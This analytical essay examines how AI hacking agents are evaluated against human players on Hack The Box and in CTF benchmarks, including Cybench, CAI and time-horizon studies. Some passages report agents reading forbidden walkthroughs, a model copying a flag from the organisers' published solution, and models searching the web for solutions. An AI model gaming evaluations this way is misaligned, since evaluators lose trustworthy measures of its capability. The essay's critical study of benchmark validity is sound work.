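In *MazeRunner*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested agents directly on Hack The Box machines. PentestGPT v2 and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, took over all the targets in two older collections, where the model often recognised the target and recalled a known solution. On ten machines released between February and April 2026, each agent gained ordinary user access to two and full control of none. The researchers' own agent, MazeRunner, gained at least ordinary user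 access to six, including full control of two. The older targets were also simpler, so recalling known solutions explains only part of the difference between the old and new results.

Li and colleagues had forbidden the agents to read walkthroughs for the ten machines, but in at least two cases an agent read one anyway, and they discarded everything it did afterwards. They also argue that online walkthroughs inflated the results that Deng and colleagues reported for PentestGPT v2, because Deng's team checked only the release dates of official walkthroughs, while the agent could also search for unofficial ones. If so, the agent's perfect record on Easy and Medium machines in Season 8 is less impressive than it looked. However, Li and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, and they used a different model, different machines and a cap on how much text the model could process. Any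 of these could account for some of the gap between the two teams' results.

The best evidence that agents mostly solve challenges themselves is *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which examined the logs of six recent models on 240 older challenges, some from Hack The Box. The models recovered 1,056 flags. In 72.9 per cent of cases the log showed a real attack before the flag appeared, and in another 10.9 per cent human reviewers confirmed that the model had worked out the flag by reasoning. Only 17 flags, or 1.6 per cent, came from memory or an outside source. In one of these cases Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the target and took the flag from the organisers' published solution. A far more common shortcut was reading a flag that was accessible without an attack, which happened in 151 cases.

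This audit can catch a model that remembers a flag, but not one that remembers the method. An agent that recalls a walkthrough and carries out each step would count as having made a genuine attack, just as a person who follows a walkthrough can still obtain a rotating flag. *PentestEval* (2025) found no consistent advantage on tasks whose vulnerabilities had become public before the models' training ended. This is mildly reassuring, but knowing about a vulnerability helps much less than knowing the complete route through a machine.

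### Human players read walkthroughs too

Human players also learn from walkthroughs, so one could argue that it is unfair to hold this against an agent. 0xdf says there is nothing wrong with using them to build skills, and NVISO recommends reading other people's solutions after finishing a machine. One player on a forum said that 75 per cent of the site's value came from writing walkthroughs and comparing them with other people's.

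The reply is right about walkthroughs for other machines, since a person or agent that has studied a hundred of them and then takes over a new machine has shown skill. But a person who follows Brainfuck's own walkthrough, or an agent that remembers it, hasn't shown that they can break into an Insane machine unaided. The 6,521 system owns include an unknown number of people who followed the walkthrough, so they can't serve as a baseline for independent work by people or agents.

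Hack The Box's rules set a reasonable standard for both. Players must understand the techniques they used and be able to explain why the solution works and reproduce the reasoning independently. Burket and colleagues had begun to develop problems that could test this. The substance of these problems changes between versions, so a memorised solution isn't enough. They left them out of the 2014 contest because they couldn't easily make the versions equally difficult. They also found such problems harder to write for experts, because an expert problem often depends on one surprising twist, and a player who has seen it already knows the hard part.

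## Cybench's first-solve times from four competitions

The first team to solve a challenge in a live contest has no published walkthrough to follow, so its time avoids the main problem with Brainfuck's solve count. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built *Cybench*, a test for AI agents, around such times. They took 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions and worked out how long the first human team needed to solve each one. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes and are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many tasks fall between 5 and 10 minutes as between 5 and 10 hours.

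Earlier collections of challenges, such as one from New York University's student contest, graded difficulty by the points organisers assigned. Zhang and colleagues object that organisers choose these points before any competitor has seen the challenge. For example, they judge Cell, which has the highest difficulty rating in the New York University set, comparable to RPGO, a Cybench task that took the first team to solve it 45 minutes. Cybench's hardest tasks took several hours to be solved for the first time.

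Researchers can also do arithmetic with first-solve times, unlike difficulty labels. A 40-minute task took the first team twice as long as a 20-minute one, but nobody can say how many times harder a Hard machine is than a Medium one.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In the 2024 tests, each model had one attempt per task and at most 15 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks, seven of the 40 (17.5 per cent), and GPT-4o solved five. No model solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes. With three attempts and either web search or a more flexible terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 20 per cent but still solved no task above 11 minutes.

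The 11-minute record reflects a single solve, and the models were much less reliable than it might suggest. At least one model solved 73 per cent of the tasks with first-solve times of 11 minutes or less, so there were at least 11 such tasks. The eight models had 31 solves in total, so at most 35 per cent of their attempts at these tasks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues write that most of these attempts succeeded, which contradicts their table of scores.

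Cybench's public leaderboard lists the longest first-solve time among the tasks each model has solved. A single lucky solve or badly recorded human time can determine that figure.

Scores rose quickly, and by November 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was solving about 82 per cent of a subset of Cybench at the first attempt, according to *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025). If the subset covers the same range of first-solve times as the full set, and the model failed only on the longest tasks, its limit would be about seven and a half hours, some 40 times the 2024 limit. Both assumptions are rough. But a model with that score would fail only about seven tasks in a set of 40, which leaves little room to distinguish it from a better one.

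Researchers were still using the benchmark in July 2026. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used 39 of the tasks, allowed three submissions for each and averaged the results of three runs. Its scores aren't strictly comparable with Anthropic's score on its subset, or with the 2024 scores, which came from single attempts.

### Four contests and four ways of timing

Zhang and colleagues warn that a first-solve time depends on who entered the competition and on how the time was calculated. They had to reconstruct the times differently for each competition.

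| Competition | Tasks | Teams | Basis of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box, Cyber Apocalypse 2024 | 17 | 4,493 | Fastest of eight teams, counted from the start of the event |
| SekaiCTF, 2022 and 2023 | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcement, counted from the challenge's release |
| GlacierCTF, 2023 | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcement, counted from the start of the event |
| HKCert | 2 | over 500 | Estimates from organisers' messages |

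For the Hack The Box contest, Zhang and colleagues copied timestamps by hand from the eight teams that had solved every challenge and took the earliest for each task. Any of the other 4,485 teams could have solved a particular challenge sooner, for instance a team with a very good cryptographer but nobody who could do the web tasks, so the 17 Hack The Box times are upper limits on the real first-solve times.

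The two HKCert times are weaker. Four hours into the event, the organisers released a second wave of challenges without specifying which ones it contained. Fifty-two minutes later, they announced that four teams had solved a challenge called MOTP. Because MOTP was labelled easy, Zhang and colleagues assumed that it belonged to the second wave and gave it a time of 52 minutes. If it had been available from the start, the correct figure would be more than five times as long. The time therefore depends partly on an organiser's difficulty label, which they had wanted to avoid. This also affects a result, because MOTP is the 52-minute task that GPT-4o solved when the researchers broke it into guiding questions.

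The order in which teams choose tasks matters most when solve times are counted from the start of the event. If a player solves three puzzles in a row and spends an hour on each, the recorded times will be one, two and three hours. In a contest with thousands of teams, somebody will probably start with the third puzzle, so its first-solve time will be close to an hour. That is less likely with only eight teams, so some of the Hack The Box times may include time spent on other challenges. The 24 hours and 54 minutes for Cybench's hardest task probably also include some sleep.

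Zhang and colleagues list the number of teams in each contest but not the number of people in each team. A first-solve time of one hour could represent five hours of labour if five teammates worked on the challenge together, or one hour if they each took a different challenge.

There is some evidence that first-solve times from the four contests are comparable. In every contest, the 2024 models failed all tasks with first-solve times above 11 minutes. We might expect the cut-off to vary if a minute at SekaiCTF reflected a very different level of difficulty from a minute at Hack The Box. But the models solved so few tasks that a twofold or threefold difference between contests could easily have gone unnoticed.

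### The fastest of many teams

A first-solve time is the fastest time among all the teams in a contest, so it tends to fall as more teams enter, even if the teams are no better. Suppose a hypothetical puzzle takes the typical team four hours and two thirds of teams between two and eight hours, with times following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. About one team in a hundred will then finish within 48 minutes. A contest with ten teams has roughly a one in ten chance of including such a team, while a contest with 1,000 teams will have about ten of them.

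| Teams | Typical team's time | Likely first-solve time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 hours | 85 minutes |
| 100 | 4 hours | 44 minutes |
| 1,000 | 4 hours | 26 minutes |

The rows differ only in the number of entrants, but a researcher using first-solve times would rate the puzzle more than three times as hard in the smallest contest as in the largest.

The likely first-solve time would be 27 minutes with GlacierCTF's 831 teams and 20 minutes with Hack The Box's 4,493, so the number of entrants alone makes only a modest difference between these two contests. Differences in the teams' skill could easily outweigh it. If GlacierCTF's teams were typically twice as fast as Hack The Box's, GlacierCTF's likely first-solve time would be about 14 minutes, earlier than Hack The Box's.

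The gap between the first team and the typical team is much larger. In this example the first team is about nine times faster with 831 entrants and about 12 times faster with 4,493. The example also assumes that every team starts at once and eventually finishes. In real contests many teams never solve the hard challenges, so the typical entrant may have no solve time. First-solve times on a permanent platform such as Hack The Box are also extreme values, but nobody knows how many players were trying.

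It isn't obvious where a working security professional would fall between the two. Contest regulars practise the common types of puzzle and keep code ready to reuse, which a professional with more experience of real systems may not do. But some of the best professionals probably don't enter contests.

### From human times to a time horizon

To calculate a time horizon, a researcher gives each task a human time, runs the model on all the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

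P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time in minutes, θ is the model's ability, and a is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula comes from item response theory, which exam designers invented to put students' ability and questions' difficulty on a common scale. Peters explains that METR's contribution was to use human time as the measure of difficulty.

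When log₂ t equals θ, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The 50 per cent horizon is therefore 2^θ minutes. A model with a θ of 5 has a horizon of 32 minutes. If a is 1, it will succeed on 73 per cent of 16-minute tasks, 50 per cent of 32-minute tasks and 27 per cent of 64-minute tasks.

If typical players took exactly five times as long as the first team on every task, and a researcher used their times instead, every task would move 2.32 units along the scale, because log₂ 5t is log₂ t plus 2.32. Adding 2.32 to θ would leave every predicted probability unchanged, so the best-fitting curve would keep its shape and move with the tasks. The new horizon would be 2 to the power (θ + 2.32), which is five times the old one. The model with a horizon of 32 minutes would then have one of 160 minutes, despite having solved the same tasks.

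Both figures are correct. The first means that the model solves half the tasks on which the fastest team needs 32 minutes, and the second that it solves half the tasks on which a typical player needs 160 minutes. Quoting a horizon without saying whose times it is based on is misleading, and so is comparing it with a horizon from a study that timed other people. Horizons calculated from ordinary players' times, as in some 2025 contests, will be longer than those based on winners' times.

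AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a set of predictions about rapid AI progress, does specify its human baseline. It defines a "hacking horizon" by the time a top professional team of five would need. This is a demanding standard, because an hour of the team's time is five hours of expert work.

The horizon also depends on the chosen success rate. AISI uses 80 per cent, which gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. With a curve steepness of 1, a model's 80 per cent horizon is about 38 per cent as long as its 50 per cent horizon, so the two can't be plotted on one chart without conversion.

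The method also stops working when a model solves nearly every task, because there are too few failures to locate the point at which its success rate drops. This happened with AISI's own tasks in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest, each rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate horizons. Cybench has only a few tasks of eight hours or more, so the strongest models of 2026 probably exceed what it can measure too.

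### The six-minute horizon of 2025

Peters, a software engineer, applied the method to hacking in a self-funded hobby project posted on the discussion site LessWrong in July 2025. The study combined five sets with 552 tasks in total. Peters kept nearly all the first-solve times for Cybench's 40 tasks, and the times for the other 512 tasks were estimates. Peters completed some of the shortest tasks by hand and used them as reference points. For three of the sets, Peters estimated times for a few tasks, asked Claude 4 Opus to estimate others, reviewed its answers and repeated the process.

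Two of those three sets consist of CTF challenges, and Peters used Cybench tasks as the reference points for both. First-solve times therefore influenced the length assigned to 190 tasks, including every task longer than four minutes. An error in Cybench's times would also have affected the lengths assigned to many tasks outside Cybench.

The best models of mid-2025 had a 50 per cent horizon of about six minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every five months since 2019. METR's horizon for software tasks was then about an hour. Peters attributed this tenfold gap partly to the first-solve times. Those times could plausibly produce a gap that large, since the first team in the hypothetical contest above was nine to 12 times faster than the typical one. Multiplying the CTF times by ten would raise the horizon substantially, though not exactly tenfold, because the very short terminal tasks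 would keep their times.

Peters also suggests that hacking may really be harder for models than programming. An attack often requires a long search with little feedback, and one wrong step can ruin it, whereas a programmer can usually see an error and correct it. The study can't separate this explanation from the effect of the choice of human times. That would require timing similar people on both kinds of task.

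Peters gave each model one attempt per task and at most 15 or 25 tool calls per CTF challenge. These tight limits probably lowered the scores, particularly on long tasks. Oddly, OpenAI's small o4-mini model slightly outperformed the larger o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters found no error in the logs and thought chance was the most likely reason, because each model had only one try at each task and few tasks were longer than about ten minutes.

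Other problems could have raised the scores. Peters is almost certain that the models had seen many of the tasks in training. Peters also caught them searching the web for walkthroughs several times before restricting their network access.

The five-month trend is based on just seven models. Peters assigned the two oldest, GPT-2 and GPT-3, a score of zero on all the CTF challenges without testing either model. That is a reasonable guess for models of their age, but it means the early part of the trend depends entirely on short terminal commands with estimated human times.

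### Times from professionals

In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, Peters announced a larger study, led by Jack Payne, that would run each model three to five times and add tasks based on real software vulnerabilities. It would also pay a security expert to estimate task times and reconcile the estimates with first-solve times where these existed. Peters explains in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the project led to the Lyptus Research study with ten professionals. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that the professionals helped calibrate time estimates for 291 tasks. Based on these estimates, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours.

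The horizon rose from six minutes to 3.1 hours in about nine months, a factor of 31. Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024. At that pace, the horizon would have reached only about 18 minutes, roughly a tenth of the actual figure. The newest models did beat the trend, and the tasks and the limits on the models had also changed. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus increased its budget from two million tokens to ten million, so the limits matter a great deal. But the new human times probably account for a large part of the difference.

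*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the Lyptus study, gives a range of human times for each set of tasks. These ranges differ from Peters's earlier times.

| Task set | Peters, 2025 | Lyptus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (terminal commands) | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash (terminal commands) | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes |
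| InterCode-CTF (school level) | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41.3 minutes |
| NYU CTF (university level) | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35.4 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench (professional level) | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37.4 minutes to 6.3 hours |

Cybench's shortest time rose 19-fold, while its longest fell to a quarter. These ratios are only suggestive, because Lyptus used fewer tasks overall than Peters, so the ends of the two ranges may belong to different challenges. Both changes make sense, though. The fastest of several thousand teams is likely to beat an ordinary professional by a wide margin on an easy puzzle. On a very hard one, the contest clock keeps running while the team sleeps or works on something else, and a professional's working time excludes those hours.

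If that is right, no single multiplier converts first-solve times into professionals' times. Multiplying all of Cybench's times by five or ten would still underestimate how long professionals take on the easy tasks, and would greatly overestimate how long they take on the hardest ones.

Uneven changes like these also affect the doubling time. Multiplying every task's time by the same factor would raise every model's horizon by that factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. But if the times for short tasks increase by a larger factor than those for long ones, the horizons of older, weaker models rise proportionally more than those of newer, stronger ones, and progress looks slower. This may be why Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019, about twice Peters's figure. Extending Peters's trend back to 2019 would give GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, whereas Lyptus put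 it at 30 seconds.

Estimates for recent models agree more closely. In February 2026 AISI used its own tasks and experts, with the 80 per cent threshold, to calculate a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024. That is fairly close to Lyptus's 5.7 months, but AISI had estimated eight months three months earlier, and the two newest models it tested after February were well above both trends.

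## CAI's times on Hack The Box against the first human solver

Cybench used first-solve times to grade tasks, while Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that works on robot security, used them as times to beat. In 2025 the company tested CAI (Cybersecurity AI), its open-source framework for building hacking agents, on 18 challenges and 11 machines from Hack The Box, and compared CAI's time on each with the first human solver's.

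*CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that connects a language model to tools such as a command line and web search. A person can interrupt the agent with a keystroke and advise it. This test used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that is far behind current ones, and lasted seven days. Several copies of the agent often ran at once without sharing information, while one researcher watched them in separate terminals.

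CAI worked mostly alone, but a person helped on some tasks. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't say which ones, so a reader can't tell which times CAI achieved without help.

CAI finished the 18 challenges in a total of 41 minutes 30 seconds. The first human solvers' times add up to almost ten days, so the paper reports that CAI was 346 times faster. CAI was faster than the first human on 15 of the 18. On the machines, it was slower than the first human on ten of the 11 and took 27 hours in total, compared with 16 for the humans. Both lists contain only tasks that CAI solved, so the ratios don't reflect how often it fails. The paper doesn't explain how the team chose the tasks.

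### Three puzzles behind the 346

The ratio here is the human time divided by CAI's time, so a number above 1 means that CAI was faster. (The paper's captions define it the other way round, but its figures only fit this definition.) For the 18 challenges, the totals are 862,921 seconds for the humans and 2,490 seconds for CAI:

862,921 / 2,490 = 346.6

Most of the human total comes from three tasks, each of which a human first solved more than two days after release. They are SpookyPass (417,540 seconds), Alien Cradle (199,320) and Extraterrestrial Persistence (199,260). Together they make up 816,120 seconds, or 94.6 per cent of the total. CAI solved all three in 135 seconds. Without them, the calculation becomes:

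(862,921 − 816,120) / (2,490 − 135) = 46,801 / 2,355 = 19.9

The first human solver took about six hours on The Needle and just under four on Spookifier, two of the remaining challenges. These two account for three quarters of the remaining human time, and without them the ratio falls to about 6.

| Challenges included | Human total | CAI total | Ratio of totals | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
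| All 18 | 862,921 s | 2,490 s | 346.6 | 4.5 |
| Without the three longest | 46,801 s | 2,355 s | 19.9 | 3.2 |
| Without the five longest | 11,689 s | 1,966 s | 5.9 | 2.3 |

The median changes much less. The middle two of the 18 ratios are 4.28 (Deterministic) and 4.71 (BabyEncryption), so the median is about 4.5. It would be the same if the first human had solved SpookyPass in two minutes instead of almost five days.

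Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues at one point call the 346 an average speed-up, but it is a ratio of total times, in which each task counts in proportion to its length. The average of the 18 separate ratios would be more than 1,600, mostly because the ratio for SpookyPass is almost 22,000. A ratio of totals makes sense when the human total represents work that somebody would have to pay for. It doesn't make sense here, because it is very unlikely that anyone worked on SpookyPass for four days. The median is a better guide to how CAI did on a typical challenge in the set.

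The results by subject depend even more on one or two challenges. The paper reports that CAI was 1,342 times faster in forensics (working out what happened from files and logs) and 891 times faster in reverse engineering. The forensics figure covers four challenges. Without Alien Cradle and Extraterrestrial Persistence, the human and CAI totals are both 181 seconds, a ratio of 1. The reverse engineering figure covers only SpookyPass and Exatlon, and CAI was slower than the first human on Exatlon.

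The same three times affect the paper's broader claim that CAI was 11 times faster and 156 times cheaper than people across 54 exercises. In that comparison, the human times for the Very Easy tasks total 852,765 seconds, and all but 1,080 of those seconds come from the ten Very Easy challenges on Hack The Box. Without the three longest tasks, the overall speed ratio falls from 11 to about 4.

The team estimated human costs by multiplying these times by $48.54 an hour. SpookyPass comes to about $5,630, although it is in Hack The Box's lowest difficulty tier. The three tasks account for roughly $11,000 of the paper's $17,218 estimate for human work.

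### How an easy puzzle gets a time of almost five days

The longest times listed for humans may not measure human work. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list a human first blood of 4 days, 19 hours and 59 minutes for the challenge *Spookypass*. But a player's page on the challenge, which copies its details from the platform, lists the holder of first blood as HTB-Bot, the site's own automated account.

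In the forum thread *First blood by HTB-Bot*, a player explains that the bot takes first blood when Hack The Box releases several challenges together but offers the prize for only one, or when a challenge comes from an earlier competition and some players would have an unfair head start. SpookyPass fits the second case and probably the first. Hack The Box used it in its 2024 Halloween contest, and *hacktheboo-2024*, the company's collection of official solutions, rates its difficulty at one star out of five.

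The recorded time of 4 days, 19 hours and 59 minutes may be the gap between the day Hack The Box prepared SpookyPass and the day players could open it. Hack The Box's *Official Spooky RSA Discussion* (2022) links to the SpookyPass thread and dates it 8 November 2024, but the player's page gives the release date as 13 November. Hack The Box's *Official hybrid unifier Discussion* (2024), the thread for another puzzle from the same contest, opened at 8 pm on 8 November. If the SpookyPass clock started then, the recorded time would end at 3:59 pm on 13 November. This is only an inference from the dates, but it explains the figure better than the puzzle's difficulty does.

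At least five of the 18 challenges had appeared in earlier contests:

| Challenge | Earlier contest | First solve on the platform | CAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpookyPass | Hack The Boo 2024 | 4 days 19 h 59 min | 19 s |
| Alien Cradle | Cyber Apocalypse 2023 | 2 days 7 h 22 min | 60 s |
| Extraterrestrial Persistence | Cyber Apocalypse 2023 | 2 days 7 h 21 min | 56 s |
| Spookifier | Hack The Boo 2022 | 3 h 45 min 31 s | 129 s |
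| An Unusual Sighting | Cyber Apocalypse 2024 | 10 s | 94 s |

Contest players' walkthroughs establish most of these links. *Hackthebox ctf 2023* covers Alien Cradle, and *2023 Cyber Apocalypse* covers Extraterrestrial Persistence. The first-solve times of the two challenges are one minute apart. One person may have opened both more than two days after release and solved them one after the other. This is plausible because CAI needed about a minute for each. Or the bot may have claimed both, as it did with SpookyPass. In either case, the two-day times are a poor measure of how hard the challenges are.

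An Unusual Sighting has the opposite problem, because the first human solver finished in ten seconds, which is hardly enough time to open a forensics task. The challenge had already appeared in the contest that *HTB Cyber Apocalypse CTF 2024 Hacker Royale* describes, so the first solver may well have had the answers ready. If so, CAI's loss on this task is meaningless, as its win on SpookyPass probably is.

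Earlier use doesn't always make the first solve faster, though. The 2022 contest that included Spookifier had 6,367 players, according to *Hack The Boo*, a walkthrough by the player who came 250th. Many of them could presumably have solved Spookifier again within minutes, yet the first solve on the platform took almost four hours. Perhaps few people were waiting for a puzzle they had already seen, but this is undocumented because Hack The Box doesn't publish how many players were trying each challenge.

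Even when a human made the first solve, the recorded time starts at the challenge's release, while CAI's presumably starts when the researcher launched the agent. Any time before the player opened the challenge therefore counts in CAI's favour.

Claude's training data may also have included walkthroughs that players published after the earlier contests, which could have helped CAI. CAI solved the two 2023 tasks in about a minute each. They are very easy, so it could plausibly have done this without walkthroughs, but the test doesn't rule out that they helped.

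### Why the machines went the other way

The machine times contain nothing as strange as SpookyPass. The slowest first solve came after a little more than six hours.

| Machine | Label | First human | CAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Medium | 9 min | 18 min | 0.50 |
| Cypher | Medium | 17 min | 2 h 2 min | 0.14 |
| Dog | Easy | 24 min | 1 h 6 min | 0.36 |
| EscapeTwo | Easy | 25 min | 1 h 11 min | 0.35 |
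| Titanic | Easy | 33 min | 1 h 25 min | 0.39 |
| Alert | Easy | 40 min | 1 h 26 min | 0.46 |
| UnderPass | Easy | 41 min | 1 h 39 min | 0.42 |
| Checker | Hard | 1 h 30 min | 4 h 34 min | 0.33 |
| Cat | Medium | 2 h 9 min | 2 h 39 min | 0.81 |
| Infiltrator | Insane | 3 h 6 min | 4 h 47 min | 0.65 |
| BigBang | Hard | 6 h 16 min | 5 h 56 min | 1.06 |

The ratio of total human time to total CAI time is 0.60, so CAI took about 1.7 times as long as the first humans. The median ratio is 0.42, so on the typical machine it took 2.4 times as long. Here too the totals make CAI look better than the median does, this time because BigBang, the only machine CAI solved faster, makes up 39 per cent of the human time.

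CAI beat the first human solver on BigBang by 20 minutes, but a person may have helped it. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the agent alone got up to 80 or 90 per cent of the way through hard tasks on its first run, and human assistance made even Insane targets possible. CAI also reached these machines later than the first solvers did. Hack The Box's *Administrator* (2024) gives that machine's release date as 9 November 2024, and the version of Claude in the test dates from 19 February 2025, so CAI started at least 14 weeks after the first human solver. By then it could have found public hints with its web search tool, though the CAI paper doesn't report whether it did.

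Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give two explanations for the contrast between challenges and machines: their agent struggles with long attacks in which each step depends on the previous one, and Hack The Box's machines are "much more competitively played" than its challenges. They think this competition makes the machines a more realistic benchmark.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. In Hack The Box's *Official ScriptKiddie Discussion*, players post as the machine goes live. One calls the release "silent and intense", and another jokes about having missed the year's only chance at first blood. One thread isn't enough to show how many people race for each machine, but the table has no multi-day times, which suggests that somebody usually starts soon after release.

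The challenges provide a rough test. Nine of them were first solved in under six minutes, so someone was clearly ready for them. On these nine, the humans' times total 1,413 seconds and CAI's total 1,180, a ratio of 1.2, and CAI was faster on six. That ratio is far below 346, though choosing the tasks on which humans were fastest biases the comparison against CAI. CAI still did better on these short puzzles than on the machines. Stronger human competition therefore seems to explain most of the fall from 346 to about 1, and the length of the machines may explain why CAI was slower than the humans on them.

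The paper also argues that CAI could finish all 11 machines in under six hours by attacking them in parallel, compared with 16 hours for the best humans. But six hours is CAI's time on its slowest machine, while 16 hours is the sum of the human times. If the 11 human winners also worked in parallel, they would need 6 hours and 16 minutes, only 20 minutes longer than 11 copies of CAI. The advantage of parallel agents is that one researcher can supervise all 11, whereas the human total required a very fast player on each machine.

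### Labels against first-solve times

The human times don't follow the difficulty labels closely. The first human solvers finished two Medium machines, Administrator and Cypher, faster than any of the five Easy ones. Cat, another Medium machine, took them longer than Checker, which is Hard. BigBang, also Hard, took twice as long as Infiltrator, the only Insane machine.

These machines form 41 pairs with different difficulty labels. In 29 of those pairs (71 per cent), the machine with the harder label had the longer first-solve time, compared with about half expected from random labels. Ten of the 12 exceptions are between Easy and Medium machines. In the 26 pairs that include a Hard or Insane machine, the labels matched the order of first-solve times 24 times, so they at least separate Hard and Insane machines from the rest.

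Players have reached similar conclusions about the two fast Medium machines. In *Administrator* (2025), one player calls the machine the easiest they had taken over on Hack The Box and says the community rating seems to match. That player had recently taken a course on the same kind of Windows network, which probably helped. Administrator also gives players a working username and password at the start, so they skip the usual first stage of breaking in. In *Cypher*, another player calls the machine "more of an Easy" and guesses that its Medium label reflects the number of steps.

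These opinions don't prove that the labels were wrong, since a specialist can quickly solve a machine that would take most people hours. CAI also took almost twice as long on Cypher as on Dog, which is rated Easy. Ownership figures don't show whether the labels were right either. Administrator's 9,417 system owns are 97 per cent of its 9,666 user owns, almost the same as the 96 per cent for Brainfuck, an Insane machine.

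The first-solve times contradict the difficulty labels even more sharply for the challenges. No Easy challenge took its first human solver more than 1 hour and 5 minutes, but half of the Very Easy ones took at least 3 hours and 45 minutes. CAI's times fit the labels better, with a median of 77 seconds on the Very Easy challenges and 140 seconds on the Easy ones. This is another sign that the long human times reflect how the platform released the challenges rather than how hard they were.

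For the same reason, it is hard to say whether CAI does worse as tasks get harder. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that its relative performance declines with difficulty, but all 18 challenges are Very Easy or Easy, and all the Medium, Hard and Insane tasks are machines. Among the machines alone, CAI was slowest relative to the first humans on the Easy tier, as they note later. It took 2.5 times as long as the first humans on the Easy machines, 1.9 times as long on the Medium ones and 1.4 times as long on the two Hard ones. This may be because a fast human can finish an easy machine almost without stopping to think, which leaves an agent little room to gain time.

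### A top-500 place after a week

CAI also earned points on Hack The Box's public scoreboard. It ranked in the top 90 in Spain on the fifth day, the top 50 on the sixth, and the top 30 on the seventh, when it was also in the top 500 worldwide.

A member's place depends on a score that Hack The Box calculates in two stages. It first adds up the points for all the active machines, challenges and fortresses (larger targets for experienced members) that the member has solved, including any first-blood bonuses. It then multiplies the sum by the member's ownership percentage:

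ownership = (system owns + user owns / 2 + challenge owns / 10) / (machines + machines / 2 + challenges / 10) × 100

The numerator counts what the member has solved, and the denominator counts everything active. Fully taking over a machine, by capturing both flags, adds 1.5 to the numerator, and solving a challenge adds 0.1, so one machine counts as much as 15 challenges.

Suppose there are 20 active machines and 150 active challenges, so the denominator of the ownership fraction is 20 + 10 + 15 = 45. A member who takes over five machines worth 30 points each has 150 points and an ownership of 7.5 / 45, or 16.7 per cent, for a score of 25. A member who takes over ten such machines has 300 points and 33.3 per cent ownership, for a score of 100. Doubling the number of machines quadruples the score, so an agent that works through much of the active list can climb very quickly.

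If all 29 of CAI's tasks were active, they would add 18.3 to the top line, 16.5 of it from the machines. CAI's rank would then depend mainly on the machines, where it was slower than the first human on all but one, and very little on the challenges that produced the 346 figure. Speed barely affects the scoreboard because, apart from the first-blood bonus, solving a machine earns the same points in its last active week as on its first night.

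Members also lose all their points for a task when it retires, according to Gordon's *Introduction to Hack The Box*. A player who took over every machine and then stopped for a year would have no machine points left. The scoreboard therefore ranks people by how much of the current material they have solved and leaves out strong hackers who haven't played lately.

This makes a week less remarkable than it sounds. Only the active tasks count, and nearly all the active machines are available on the first day, so a new member doesn't have to catch up with years of other people's work. CAI's times on the 29 tasks add up to 27 hours and 45 minutes, which a person could fit into a week of evenings and a weekend. Few people could solve the same tasks in that time, but the first human solvers' times on the machines total only 16 hours.

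The significance of a top-500 rank depends on how many players are counted. Hack The Box's *Ready to take on real-life attack scenarios?*, a newsletter from 2024, puts the community at 2.7 million, which would place CAI in the top 0.02 per cent. Most of those members probably weren't competing. Season 8, the ranked competition that PentestGPT v2 entered in 2025, had 8,036 active participants. Seasons have their own scoreboard, but if about that many people were competing for points on the main scoreboard, 500th place would put CAI in roughly the top 6 per cent.

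Even so, the ranking is a much stronger result than PentestGPT's top 1 per cent, which would have included about 6,700 members. It shows that CAI, with occasional human help, could solve more of Hack The Box's current material in a week than almost all members had solved at the time. The scoreboard doesn't separate the agent's work from the researcher's, so the ranking reflects their combined work.

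## Agents' ranks in AI vs. Humans and Cyber Apocalypse 2025

Teams in a contest all get the same tasks over the same few days, so a contest rank should be easier to interpret than CAI's place on Hack The Box's permanent scoreboard. In March 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, worked with Hack The Box to open two contests to AI agents. Palisade's Petrov and Volkov then compared the agents with the human teams.

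AI vs. Humans ran for 48 hours from 14 March. Its 20 challenges covered only cryptography and reverse engineering, and a team could solve all of them on its own computer. Palisade wanted to make participation easy for agents, and aimed for a difficulty at which one of its own agents would solve about half the tasks. Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box's large annual contest, began on 21 March and lasted about five days. It had 62 challenges in 11 categories, and about two thirds of the challenges involved a remote machine.

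The last two columns of this table show each rank divided by the number of registered teams (403 in AI vs. Humans and 8,129 in Cyber Apocalypse) and by the number of teams that solved at least one challenge (158 and 3,994).

| Contest | Agent | Solved | Rank | Top share, registered teams | Top share, teams with a solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | CAI | 19 of 20 | 20 | 5% | 13% |
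| | Palisade Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5% | 13% |
| | FCT | 19 | 30 | 7% | 19% |
| | imperturbable | 19 | 33 | 8% | 21% |
| | Cyagent | 18 | 34 | 8% | 22% |
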